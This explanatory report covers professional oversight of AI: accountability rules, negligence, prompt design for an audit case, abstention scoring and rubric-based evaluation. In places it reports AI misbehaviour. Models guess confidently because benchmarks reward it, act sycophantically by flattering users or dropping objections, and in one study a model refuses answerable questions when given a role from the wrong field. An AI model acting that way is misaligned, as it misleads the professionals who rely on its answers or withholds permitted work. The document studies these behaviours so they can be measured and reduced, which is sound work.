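Critics of these rules argue that a required signature can become a formality that shifts blame to the signer. A firm could buy a system to save money, give a junior employee 96 seconds per file, and point to the junior's signature when something goes wrong. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, one speaker complains that too many people treat human oversight as a cure-all and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is overseeing it.

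The usual justification for reserving a decision to a qualified person is that someone must answer to the client. A client who has lost money needs a person or firm to complain to, and an insurer who will pay. A regulator can fine a firm or end a solicitor's career, but it cannot do anything comparable to a language model. A professional with something to lose also has a reason to refuse to sign.

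That reply is convincing only if the people who set the workload are held responsible. The SRA's rules partly do this by holding firms and managers, as well as individual solicitors, accountable for supervision. SB 947 penalises the employer, and once it is clear that a system was used, the employer must prove that it followed the law or did not mainly rely on the system. But at $500 per violation, the penalty may cost a large employer less than a careful review would. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law and can also ask a court for punitive damages.

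A signature can make someone accountable for a decision without making the decision more accurate. A solicitor who signs 200 letters without reading them can be sued over their errors but has caught none of them. In the expected-cost test, the firm should then enter zero for the share of errors that review catches, even though the law requires the signature.

Signatures do not seem to have prevented misuse so far. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, and some of its investigations concern supervision, according to Today's Conveyancer. In August, it issued a warning notice, *Misuse of AI* (2026). The number of reports is a poor measure of how common misuse is, because someone has to notice misuse before it can be reported.

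### When not using AI becomes negligent

Courts have penalised lawyers who used AI carelessly and filed invented cases. Professionals may also become liable for not using AI. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) accepts that lawyers may eventually have to use generative AI to do some tasks competently. No court seems to have ruled yet, in a reported case, that a professional was negligent for not using a language model.

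An American case about tugboats suggests how a court might find it negligent not to use a new technology. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost the barges they were towing in a storm off New Jersey. They had no working radios and so missed the forecasts that would have sent them into harbour. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the judge, Learned Hand, held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. In a later case he generalised the idea, reasoning that leaving out a precaution is negligent if the precaution would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss.

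The invented law firm with 600 leases can make the same comparison. Suppose its lawyers get 3% of break dates wrong, each error costs $10,000, and an AI system used as a second reader would catch a fifth of those errors. The system would save an average of 0.03 × 0.2 × $10,000 = $60 per lease. If it costs $1 per lease to run and its false alarms take up $10 of a lawyer's time, the firm would struggle to justify not using it. This argument depends on good evidence that the system catches a fifth of the errors, and nobody has such evidence yet for most expert tasks.

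English law gives professionals more protection. They are generally not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of their peers accepts, provided the practice stands up to logical analysis. As long as many respected doctors work without an AI tool, others are legally safe doing the same. This protection will weaken if trials show a clear benefit and most of the profession adopts the tool. For now, the same test makes it riskier to depart from accepted practice on an AI system's advice than to ignore that advice, so a cautious doctor may use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. Patients would then lose much of the benefit when the system is right and usual practice is wrong.

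A patient who sues would also have to prove that the tool would have made a difference. In the MASAI trial, AI-supported screening had 12% fewer interval cancers than screening by two radiologists, a difference that could have been due to chance. If two radiologists miss a woman's cancer at a clinic that doesn't use the software, the trial's figures suggest only about a one in eight chance that AI-supported screening would have found it. A court normally requires more than one in two. Her lawyers could get better evidence by running the software on her old mammogram. They would need the version available at the time, because a newer one might find a cancer the old one would have missed.

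## Writing a prompt that asks for professional judgement

Once a firm knows which parts of a decision it may delegate, someone has to write the prompt, meaning the instructions and material the AI system works from. A good prompt produces an answer that a qualified person can check step by step.

In this invented case, an auditor is checking a company's accounts for the year to 30 June 2026. On that date, one customer owed the company €400,000 and was 95 days late in paying. The customer paid €50,000 on 20 August, and the company's finance director says the customer is refinancing (arranging new loans to pay its debts). The company has made a €20,000 allowance for the part of the debt it expects to lose. It is now mid-September, and the auditor must judge whether the company should write the debt down further.

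A busy auditor might attach the customer's account and type "Should we write this down?" The system would probably return a fluent answer, but it would have to guess who "we" are, which rules apply, what the finance director said and what "write down" means. The last guess is the riskiest, because the two kinds of write-down have very different rules.

### What the accounting rules require

The company follows the IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 9 Financial Instruments* (2014). Under IFRS 9, a company writes off all or part of a debt when it has no reasonable expectation of recovering that amount. Otherwise it keeps the debt in its books and deducts an allowance for the loss it expects. A customer that paid €50,000 last month may well pay more, so there is no good case for writing off the whole debt. The auditor instead has to judge whether an allowance of €20,000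 is large enough.

For ordinary customer invoices, the allowance must cover expected losses over the whole life of the debt. An AI system may instead cite the presumption in IFRS 9 that credit risk has risen significantly once a payment is more than 30 days late. That presumption helps to decide when a company must switch from 12 months of expected losses to lifetime losses on other assets, such as loans. The allowance for ordinary invoices covers lifetime losses from the start, so an AI system that relies on the presumption has applied the wrong rule.

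IFRS Community's *Impairment of Financial Assets (IFRS 9)* explains that a company must presume a customer defaults no later than 90 days after the due date, unless it has reliable evidence for a later date. A customer in default may still pay most of what it owes, but an allowance of only 5% at 95 days needs a good explanation.

The company must also weigh the possible outcomes by their probability, so it can't ignore the chance that the refinancing fails just because success is more likely. Suppose that the customer will pay in full if the refinancing succeeds, but only another €100,000 if it fails. Failure would then cost the company €250,000, and the expected loss is:

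chance of failure × €250,000

This leaves out the value lost through late payment, which IFRS 9 also counts. The company's €20,000 allowance is right only if the chance of failure is 8%. If the chance is 40%, the allowance should be €100,000. If materiality for this audit is €50,000, the shortfall is material when the chance of failure is above 28%, because the allowance should then be more than €70,000. The auditor has no evidence yet of what the chance is.

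The IFRS Foundation's *International Accounting Standard 10 Events after the Reporting Period* (IAS 10, 2003) governs how the company treats the August payment. If an event between the year end and the day the directors authorise the accounts is evidence of conditions at the year end, the company must adjust the accounts for it, but it must not adjust them for conditions that arose afterwards. ICAB, the accountancy institute of Bangladesh, reproduces one of the standard's examples, in which a customer's bankruptcy after the year end usually confirms that the customer's debt was already impaired by the year end.

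The customer still owed €400,000 on 30 June, so the €50,000 does not reduce the year-end debt. The payment is evidence of how much the company could recover, and the strength of that evidence depends on where the customer got the money. Cash from ordinary sales suggests that the customer could already pay something in June. A loan from a lender who first appeared in August is much weaker evidence of that.

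### Rebuilding the prompt

A better prompt starts with the decision and who will use the answer:

> I am auditing a company's accounts for the year ended 30 June 2026. It has made a loss allowance of €20,000 against a trade debt of €400,000. Help me judge whether that allowance is reasonable. The audit partner will use your answer to decide whether to ask the company to change it. Materiality is €50,000.

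The company decides whether to write a debt down, and the auditor decides whether the company's figure is reasonable. The weak prompt confused the two. The materiality figure helps the system focus on differences that could affect the audit.

Next come the standard and the date:

> Apply the attached paragraphs of IFRS 9 and IAS 10. Today is 14 September 2026, and the directors have not yet authorised the accounts.

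If the text is attached, the system does not have to reconstruct the rules from its training data, which may contain several editions. The auditor still has to attach the right edition. *IAS 10 Events After the Reporting Period*, a page from the British accountancy body ICAEW, helps because it separately lists amendments issued since the start of 2026. The date shows that events in July and August may count, and that more could happen before the directors sign.

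The prompt then gives the facts with their sources, and lists what the auditor does not know:

> Facts:
> - The customer owed €400,000 on 30 June, 95 days after the due date (sales ledger).
> - It paid €50,000 on 20 August (bank statement).
> - It is refinancing (the finance director told me, but I have seen no documents).
>
> I do not know whether a lender has made an offer, when the talks began, where the €50,000 came from, or what the customer could pay if the refinancing failed. Label any assumptions you make about these points.

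If the prompt left out the sources, the refinancing would look as well established as the payment. A bank statement is strong evidence, but the finance director's account is weaker because the director may prefer a small allowance, since a larger one reduces profit. Listing the unknowns makes the system less likely to fill a gap without comment. It also helps the auditor, who may realise while writing the list that one phone call would shorten it.

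The options and the arguments about them go together:

> Compare three options: accept the €20,000, ask for a larger allowance, or ask the company to write off some or all of the debt. Give the best grounds for and against each, and cite the fact or paragraph behind each ground. Do this before you recommend anything.

The order matters because a language model generates each word from the text so far. If the recommendation comes first, the arguments after it may only justify it. Asking for reasons against each option also gives the auditor reasons to work from if the recommendation is wrong.

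The prompt should also ask what would change the answer:

> Describe the evidence that would change your recommendation. Estimate how likely the refinancing would have to be to fail before your recommendation changed.

A good answer would include a calculation like the one that gave 28%. The auditor and the partner could then discuss whether the chance of failure is above or below 28%, which is easier than agreeing on an exact figure.

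Finally, the system needs to know when to stop:

> If a missing fact could change your choice between the options, do not recommend one yet. Ask me for the fact and explain why it matters. Ask no more than three questions.

In this case the system should stop and ask for the lender's offer letter or other evidence of the refinancing. The limit of three questions makes it choose the ones that matter. An auditor who gets a list of 20 may answer none of them.

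### Getting an answer in four parts

Even a detailed prompt can produce an answer that mixes facts, rules and opinions in one paragraph. The auditor can avoid this by asking for an answer in four sections, one for each part of an expert decision.

| Part | A good response in the invented case | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | €400,000 owed and 95 days late at the year end; €50,000 received in August; no documents for the refinancing | Compare it with the ledger and the bank statement |
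| Rule | Lifetime expected losses, weighted by probability; a presumption of default by 90 days; later events count if they are evidence of year-end conditions | Read the cited paragraphs |
| Application | €20,000 is enough only if the refinancing has an 8% chance of failing, assuming that failure would cost €250,000 | Redo the sum and question the assumption |
| Recommendation | Get evidence of the refinancing before choosing an option | Decide whether it follows from the other parts |

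Suppose instead that the system had given only its recommendation, an allowance of €87,500. The auditor could not tell whether any error was in the facts, the rule or the arithmetic. If the system showed each of these separately, the auditor might see that it had deducted the August payment from the year-end debt and taken 25% of the remaining €350,000. The auditor could then correct the deduction and ask where the 25% came from.

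Different people can also check the separate parts. A trainee can compare the facts with the ledger, while someone who knows IFRS 9 well checks the rule. For an important decision, the auditor could use four prompts and correct each part before moving on. This takes longer, but it keeps a mistake in the facts from carrying over into the recommendation. A reviewer should check whether the written steps support the recommendation, and not treat them as a record of the model's reasoning.

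### Telling the system when to abstain

A system may have all the facts and still be uncertain what a paragraph of IFRS 9 means. It can then guess, or it can abstain by declining to answer or responding "I don't know".

Most tests reward guessing because they score "I don't know" no better than a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

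*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher for accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though it got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the prompt. Let t be the confidence that the user wants before the system answers. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is:

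p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile when this is above 0. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, or p − pt > t − pt, and so p > t. The system should therefore answer only when its chance of being right is above t.

If t is 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. A system with an 80% chance of being right can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering, so it should answer. At 70% it can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should abstain. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but that is a slip: its own formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version.)

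A firm can also calculate the threshold from its costs. If a wrong answer does L times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is L/(1 + L). For example, if a right answer about a rule saves the auditor €200 of work and a wrong one costs €1,800 to correct, L is 9 and the threshold is 90%.

In the audit prompt, the instruction might read:

> For each fact and each rule, answer only if you are more than 75% confident. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and "I don't know" earns 0.

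The instruction applies to facts and rules because they have right answers. It works less well for the recommendation, on which two good auditors could disagree, so for that part the prompt asks for reasons and what would change the answer.

Stating an explicit penalty for wrong answers is likely to be more useful than vaguely asking a model to answer only if it knows. Kalai and colleagues made that request when they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of one of the researchers, and it gave three different dates, all wrong. When they told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the scoring rule, the models abstained more as the confidence threshold rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero on SimpleQA and would have done better by abstaining every time. With a penalty of 3, a score below zero means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers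 were right, although answering was worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 75%.

The threshold therefore makes a model more cautious but doesn't guarantee that its answers are right 75% of the time. An auditor also needs a record of the model's answers to judge whether its stated confidence can be trusted.

Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple check in which each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models but also lost some right answers. When the prompt stated the penalty, the check improved every model's score at every penalty they tested. An auditor can do the same by running the prompt twice in separate conversations and looking into any differences. However, this won't catch an error if the system misreads a paragraph the same way both times.

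### Expert roles and requests for reasoning

Many guides recommend starting a prompt with a role, such as "You are a senior audit partner". OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all encouraged this, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*. In *Playing Pretend*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested the practice on six models, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used 198 difficult science questions and 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry, running each question 25 times with each prompt.

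On the science questions, no expert role reliably improved any model's accuracy. On the other set, expert roles significantly improved only one of the six models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose accuracy rose by about 9 percentage points when it was given the role of engineering expert. But Gemini 2.5 Flash did about 10 points better on the science questions when told that it was a young child, so any single gain is weak evidence that a role helps. When Basil and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a role from the wrong field, it refused to answer in about 42% of trials, usually citing a lack of expertise.

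These were multiple-choice questions, and newer models have replaced the ones tested. A role may still affect the tone of an answer or what it covers. The audit prompt leaves out the role and instead names the partner as the reader, a fact about the task that could change what a useful answer contains.

More evidence supports asking a model to reason before it answers, but that evidence comes from narrow tasks. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Because this compares two models rather than two prompts, it doesn't show that adding "think step by step" would have helped. It also doesn't show that reasoning improves a judgement about a doubtful debt. In the audit case, a better reason to ask for written steps is that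 the auditor can check them.

### Leaving the auditor's own view out

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or please them at the expense of accuracy. An auditor could provoke it by adding "I think this customer is good for the money" to the prompt. The list of forms in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) goes well beyond open agreement, and several could appear in the audit case:

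- The system leaves out the 90-day presumption because it is unwelcome.
- It describes the refinancing as certain because the auditor sounded certain.
- It leaves the question to the auditor's experience when it should point out a problem.
- It gives a balanced account of a weak argument to avoid dismissing the finance director's view.
- It drops a sound objection when the auditor replies "Are you sure?" and offers no new evidence.

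Only the last of these is easy to notice, because the auditor has seen the earlier answer. Some tests check only for that kind. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), for example, counts an answer as sycophantic about an opinion if the model abandons its earlier position after the user objects. Such a test would miss a model that agreed with the auditor from the start.

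*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites research by Dubois and colleagues which found that sycophancy is lowest when the user asks a question, higher when they make a statement, and highest when they express a conviction. "Is the €20,000 allowance reasonable?" is therefore safer than "The €20,000 allowance is reasonable", and both are safer than "I'm convinced that €20,000 is enough".

Telling the model to ignore the user's view is much less reliable. *SWAY* (2026) tested the instruction "Do not let the user's premise influence your final answer". The instruction left sycophancy unchanged or made it worse, and it helped least when users expressed their views most strongly. A longer prompt, with ten worked examples that identified what the user was suggesting and then answered without that assumption, reduced sycophancy to almost zero in most of the models. The examples did not need to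 come from the same subject as the question. However, Claude Haiku overcorrected on one set of questions, leaning against users who expressed medium or strong commitment to a view.

Firms could also try more detailed instructions. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) uses, as a comparison, an instruction that tells the model to "treat the user's claims as hypotheses to evaluate" and not to change its answer merely because the user objects. The weak result in *SWAY* is a reason to test such wording before relying on it. *SWAY* measures how far a user's view sways the model, so a model could score perfectly and still misread IFRS 9.

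The simplest precaution is to leave the auditor's opinion out of the prompt. That opinion may be useful, especially if the auditor is experienced and has visited the customer, but they can give the observation behind it instead. "The warehouse was almost empty when I visited in June" is evidence that the system can use, while "I have a bad feeling about this customer" mostly indicates which answer would please the auditor. If the auditor later disagrees with the system's answer, they should add a fact or point to a paragraph, because an answer that changes only in response to their displeasure gives them no new information.

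Some hints will remain, because the audit prompt has to mention the company's €20,000 and the choice of facts may reveal what the auditor expects. A quick check is to run the prompt twice more, once with a sentence claiming that the allowance is too small and once with a sentence claiming that it is ample. If the recommendation changes to match the added sentence, the auditor should not rely on it. The same comparison could be added to a larger set of test tasks.

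### What a prompt cannot supply

In the invented case, perhaps the customer's owner told a sales manager in June that the bank had refused a new loan, and the sales manager told nobody. No wording of the prompt would get that fact from the AI system. A good prompt may lead the system to ask whether a lender has made an offer, but the auditor still has to find someone who knows and get evidence of the answer.

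Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their theory, in which an answer is evaluated using only the prompt and the response. If someone asks about phones but means landlines, an answer about mobiles may seem faultless to anyone who reads the conversation. Likewise, a reviewer who sees only the audit prompt and the answer could approve a well-reasoned allowance based on a refinancing that had already fallen through.

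A prompt can't transfer responsibility either. The auditor could add "You are responsible for the accuracy of this answer", and the system might produce more careful wording. But if the €20,000 proves far too low, the partner and the firm will still have to show what evidence they had and why they accepted it.

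## Writing test tasks and scoring guides that require judgement

One good answer to the audit prompt would show only that a system handled one doubtful debt well on one occasion. Before relying on it for other debts, a firm needs a set of test tasks and a rubric for scoring the answers. Benchmarks such as GDPval and the Legal Agent Benchmark can't replace these, because people outside the firm chose the tasks and decided what counts as good work. But the firm can borrow methods from benchmarks, some of which work much better than others.

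### Writing a task that recall cannot answer

A task tests judgement better if somebody who knows every rule could still get it wrong. "When must a company presume that a customer has defaulted?" is a poor test because a model may simply remember the 90-day presumption.

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) asked professionals for law and finance questions that they, their colleagues or their clients would care about, and discouraged exam-style ones. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) asked experts for work they might give a junior colleague. Each expert spent 10 to 20 hours on a task, including its rubric and the marking. A firm can save some of that time by starting from a closed file that its own staff argued about.

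The invented audit case could become this task:

> Today is Monday 14 September 2026. A client has made a €20,000 allowance against a trade debt of €400,000 in its accounts for the year to 30 June 2026. Materiality is €50,000. The audit partner must decide by Friday whether to challenge the allowance. Use the attached documents to advise the partner in no more than 500 words.

The attachments are the sales ledger, a bank statement, two emails, extracts from IFRS 9 and IAS 10, and the client's estimate that the customer could pay another €100,000 if its refinancing failed. Between them they contain five difficulties:

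| Difficulty | In the audit task | What a weak answer does |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting evidence | On 27 August the customer writes that it is still looking for a lender. On 1 September the finance director writes that a bank has agreed to lend | Believes one email and ignores the other |
| A missing fact | Nothing in the file comes from a lender | Assumes that the loan is certain, or that it will fail |
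| A tempting rule that does not apply | The extracts include the presumption about payments more than 30 days late | Applies it to an ordinary customer invoice |
| A real trade-off | Waiting for proof may delay the accounts, but a new figure now would rest on a guess | Recommends one course as if it had no cost |
| A planted issue | The €50,000 paid in August came from the owner's personal account | Treats the payment as a sign that the business has cash |

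Both emails could be true, because a bank might have agreed to lend between 27 August and 1 September. The system therefore has to read both emails, realise that it can't tell whether the finance director is lying, and ask for the bank's offer. If the director were obviously lying, the task would only test whether the system reads both emails.

The firm should also write a second version of the task, with its own rubric, that changes one important fact. For example, adding a signed loan offer dated 25 June would make the €20,000 much easier to defend. A system that gives the same advice in both versions is probably following a pattern ("old debt, so raise the allowance") instead of weighing the evidence.

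### Telling a hard task from an ambiguous one

A low score may mean that a task is hard or that nobody could tell what it required. Suppose the sales ledger listed a debt as "95 days late" without showing the date on which the days were counted. One auditor might assume the count ran to the year end, 30 June. Another might assume it ran to 14 September, which would make the debt 19 days late at the year end, with no presumption of default. Their answers would differ although both reasoned well.

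Two colleagues can check for this by doing the task separately and comparing their reasons. If they read the question differently, its author should rewrite it. If they read it the same way but weigh the evidence differently, the task calls for judgement and the rubric should accept both conclusions. If one of them missed the owner's name on the bank statement and agrees that it matters, the task is hard in the way its author intended.

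A missing fact can make a task either hard or ambiguous, depending on the rubric. In the audit task, it adds difficulty if the rubric gives credit for asking about the lender. But it would make the task unfair if the author privately assumed the loan would fall through and marked every answer against that assumption. For similar reasons, Akyürek and colleagues encouraged their experts to hint at the country or state whose law applied.

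### Turning the audit case into a rubric

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of detail in scoring. A holistic score is one overall mark, an analytic rubric has a mark for each quality, such as accuracy or clarity, and an atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no questions. Yes-or-no questions suit the audit task because they show which of the five difficulties the system handled.

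PRBench gives each criterion a weight from −10 to +10, excluding 0. Weights of 8 to 10 are for points without which an answer fails, 4 to 7 for important points and 1 to 3 for useful extras. The negative weights mirror these, down to −10 for an error that makes the answer invalid or harmful. On that scale, the audit rubric might be:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Asks for the loan offer or other written evidence from a lender | +10 |
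| Points out that the two emails give different accounts of the refinancing | +8 |
| States that €20,000 is enough only if the refinancing has about an 8% chance of failing, or less | +8 |
| Notes that the €50,000 came from the owner's personal account | +7 |
| Names a cost of waiting for evidence, such as late accounts | +7 |
| Tells the partner to accept the €20,000 as it stands | −10 |
| Deducts the August payment from the debt at 30 June | −6 |
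| Relies on the 30-day presumption | −4 |

An answer's score is the sum of the weights of the criteria it meets, divided by the sum of the positive weights, which here is 40. Suppose a memo compares the emails, identifies the owner's account and calculates the 8%, but recommends that the partner accept the allowance. It scores (8 + 7 + 8 − 10)/40, or about 33%. A memo containing only a request for the loan offer scores 10/40, or 25%.

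The second memo is less useful, but the first could lead the partner to approve a figure that is far too low. Even with the largest penalty on the scale, the first memo doesn't score below the second. A firm that would never accept a particular error should therefore fail any answer that contains it, whatever its total score.

Asking for the missing fact earns the most points because it is what a careful auditor would do next. PRBench has a similar category, "handling uncertainty", which covers clarifying questions, stated assumptions and alternative scenarios. The firm can also prepare a reply in advance. If the system asks for the loan offer, the tester sends a letter showing that the bank is still considering the application, then scores the revised advice.

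### Repairing a vague criterion

Two graders could easily disagree about whether an auditor's memo meets the criterion "shows professional scepticism". The task writer can fix this by deciding what a sceptical auditor would have written about this particular file. The criterion might then be "points out that the two emails give different accounts of the refinancing", which a grader can check against the memo.

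The second wording is better under PRBench's rules for criteria. A criterion should be correct, test one thing, have a yes-or-no answer on which most readers would agree, and contain all the information needed to score it. Together, the criteria should cover a perfect answer without counting the same point twice. "Identifies who made the payment" doesn't contain enough information, because a grader who hasn't seen the bank statement can't tell whether the name is right.

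These rules are hard to follow. In a PRBench sample task about a New Hampshire client who filmed a police officer, several criteria reward close variations on the argument that the officer had no good reason to expect privacy. An answer that omits this argument loses points several times. In ProfBench, reviewers marked 41.4% of the experts' criteria as needing improvement at some stage. One of the published examples is still vague: "Present findings clearly to allow for effective use."

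### PRBench's results

Akyürek and colleagues at Scale AI recruited 182 professionals to write 1,100 tasks, 600 in finance and 500 in law, with 19,356 criteria in total. The lawyers had law degrees, and the finance experts had a master's degree, a CFA qualification or at least six years' experience. Other experts independently reviewed the criteria and agreed that 93.9% were valid. A typical task has 16 or 17 criteria, so about one per task was disputed.

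When PRBench came out in November 2025, the best scores in finance were 0.39 on the hard set and 0.51 on the full set. In law they were 0.37 and 0.50. Each score is the average share of the available points a model earned after penalties, not the share of tasks it got right. The hard sets are the half of the tasks in each field on which the tested models scored lowest, so they include difficult tasks but also any with faulty or ambiguous rubrics.

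In newer scores for law, Muse Spark 1.3 led the table in Scale Labs' *Professional Reasoning Benchmark* on 25 October 2026 with 61.56 out of 100. These scores appear to cover the full law set, since GPT-5 Pro has 49.89, close to the original best of 0.50, so they should not be compared with the 0.37. There seem to be no newer published scores for finance or for either hard set.

GPT-6 Astra scored 48.36, slightly below the much older GPT-5 Pro. It may really be no better at this kind of advice, or its answers may meet fewer of the listed points. Length could play a small part. When Wang and colleagues set GPT-5 to be less wordy, its ProfBench answers became 31% shorter and its score fell by three points.

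Scores on particular kinds of criteria can be more useful than the total score. On the PRBench law criteria for international and corporate tax, GPT-5 scored 0.64 and Grok 4 scored 0.16. A tax adviser choosing between the two would learn much more from that gap than from their overall ranks.

### Measuring agreement between graders

Before trusting a rubric, a firm should have two people apply it separately to the same answers. The simplest measure is how often they agree, but some of that agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two auditors each make the same 100 yes-or-no decisions about whether an answer meets a criterion:

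| | Second auditor: met | Second auditor: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First auditor: met | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| First auditor: not met | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 80 decisions out of 100. Each says "met" 70% of the time, so if they had marked at random at those rates, they would both have said "met" in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases and "not met" in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. Chance alone would give 58% agreement. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that they covered:

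(0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

The correction matters most when nearly every answer passes. If the auditors had both said "met" 78 times and both said "not met" only twice, with the same 20 disagreements, they would still agree 80% of the time. But chance alone would produce about 79% agreement, so kappa would be only 0.05.

In PRBench, the average kappa between two experts was 0.589. In a check on part of ProfBench, experts reached 0.912 on a version of kappa for more than two graders. The difference may come from the criteria, the subjects or the amount of review, so one rubric's kappa is no guide to another's. A firm should find the criteria its own graders disagree about and fix those first. High agreement doesn't prove that a rubric is good, because two auditors can consistently reward the same irrelevant point.

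### Using a model as the grader

Marking 50 answers against eight criteria takes 400 decisions, so many firms will want a model to do it. In PRBench, OpenAI's o4-mini agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.603. That is encouraging, but the model still disagreed with an expert about as often as a second expert would.

A model grader may also favour some systems over others. To measure this, Wang and colleagues had experts mark reports by three models, o3, Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1, against each criterion. They then asked other models to mark the same reports and calculated how much higher or lower each grader's marks were than the experts':

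| Grader | o3's reports | DeepSeek R1's reports | Grok 4's reports | Bias (highest minus lowest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +5.5 | +4.6 | +5.0 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | −14.5 | −2.1 | −0.7 | 13.8 |

GPT-4.1 scored all three models about five percentage points higher than the experts did, so it would rank them fairly but overrate each one. GPT-4.1-nano would distort the ranking badly. Wang and colleagues were concerned that graders would favour models from their own developer, yet GPT-4.1-nano, an OpenAI model, graded OpenAI's o3 most harshly. A firm can't predict the direction of a grader's bias from its developer, so it has to compare the grader's scores with those of its own experts on answers from each system it is testing.

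More reasoning doesn't reliably help. When GPT-5-nano's reasoning effort went from low to high, its bias rose from 1.8 to 5.0 points. These graders date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Comparing answers instead of scoring them

A grader can also work without a rubric by choosing the better of two answers, which is called comparative judgement. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the two methods against each other with 51 practising lawyers, who had a median of ten years' experience.

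In such a test, neither method can serve as the answer key for the other, because each is itself a definition of quality. Yang and colleagues therefore created the quality differences themselves. They took 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, an earlier Harvey benchmark, and had Claude Opus 4.6 answer each one at an excellent, a good and an intermediate level. The prompts differed only in the level they asked for in six qualities, including depth, precision and completeness. They then checked which method ranked the answers in the intended order.

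For each task, a lawyer either scored three answers with an expert-written rubric or compared them in three pairs, but never both. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

| Measure | Comparative judgement | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Share of single comparisons won by the better answer | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per evaluation | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

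(For the rubric, the better answer wins if it gets the higher score, and a tie counts as half a win.)

Rubrics hardly seem to work at all in the first row, but the second shows a much smaller gap. The rows differ because the rank correlation compares the order after pooling the lawyers' judgements on each task, while the win rate is based on individual judgements.

Pooling comparisons can turn modest individual accuracy into a reliable result. On each task, lawyers compared each pair of levels 17 times on average. If each lawyer independently has a 66.9% chance of choosing the better answer, a majority vote among five lawyers will choose it about 79% of the time, and a vote among 17 about 93%. The actual results were close to this, with the pooled comparisons putting two levels in the right order on 83% to 97% of tasks, depending on the pair.

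Pooling helped the rubrics much less. Their average scores put two levels in the right order on only 53% to 60% of tasks. One reason is that individual rubric scores were only 54.2% accurate, so they contained little information to pool. Another is that every lawyer used the same criteria. If those criteria don't cover what makes one answer better than another, adding lawyers will make the average score more precise but won't correct it. When Yang and colleagues compared answers from different levels one criterion at a time, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties.

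Even with comparative judgement, a single lawyer chose the answer that was meant to be worse about a third of the time. A firm with one reviewer should therefore pay more attention to the win rate, and a firm with a large panel to the rank correlation.

### How much of the advantage was length

The better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons, so the lawyers might simply have preferred long answers. To test this, Yang and colleagues kept the excellent answers and had the model rewrite the weaker ones to be longer. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 of these new pairs. The excellent answer had won 70.3% of the original comparisons but only 43.7% of the new ones.

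Yang and colleagues estimated how much of the original advantage went with length by assuming that being longer helps an answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. Let L be the effect of length and Q the effect of everything else, in percentage points:

- Excellent answer longer: 50 + Q + L = 70.3
- Excellent answer shorter: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 2L = 26.6, so L is 13.3 and Q is 7.0. Length is therefore associated with 13.3 of the 20.3 points (about 66%) by which the excellent answers' original win rate exceeded 50%. Between answers of equal length, the excellent one would win about 57% of the time. That is a little above the rubrics' 54.2%, although the two figures come from different samples and length may have affected the rubric scores too.

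The two-thirds of the preference linked to length may not all be bias. A longer legal memo may cover an exception that a shorter one leaves out, and rewriting the weaker answers may have improved them. The estimate is also imprecise, since the share not linked to length could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 57%.

Another problem is that the quality differences came from prompts, and all six qualities rose or fell together, whereas a real memo might be thorough but unclear. Yang and colleagues found a similar advantage for comparative judgement on answers with mixed qualities, but only with a model as the grader. The result may also depend on these rubrics, and better ones might have narrowed the gap.

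The choices of the most experienced lawyers add to the doubt. Those with at least 20 years' experience chose the intended answer in only 55.7% of comparisons, while those with seven years or fewer did so in about 74%. The senior group was small, but they may have had a different and perhaps better idea of a good memo than the one reflected in the prompts.

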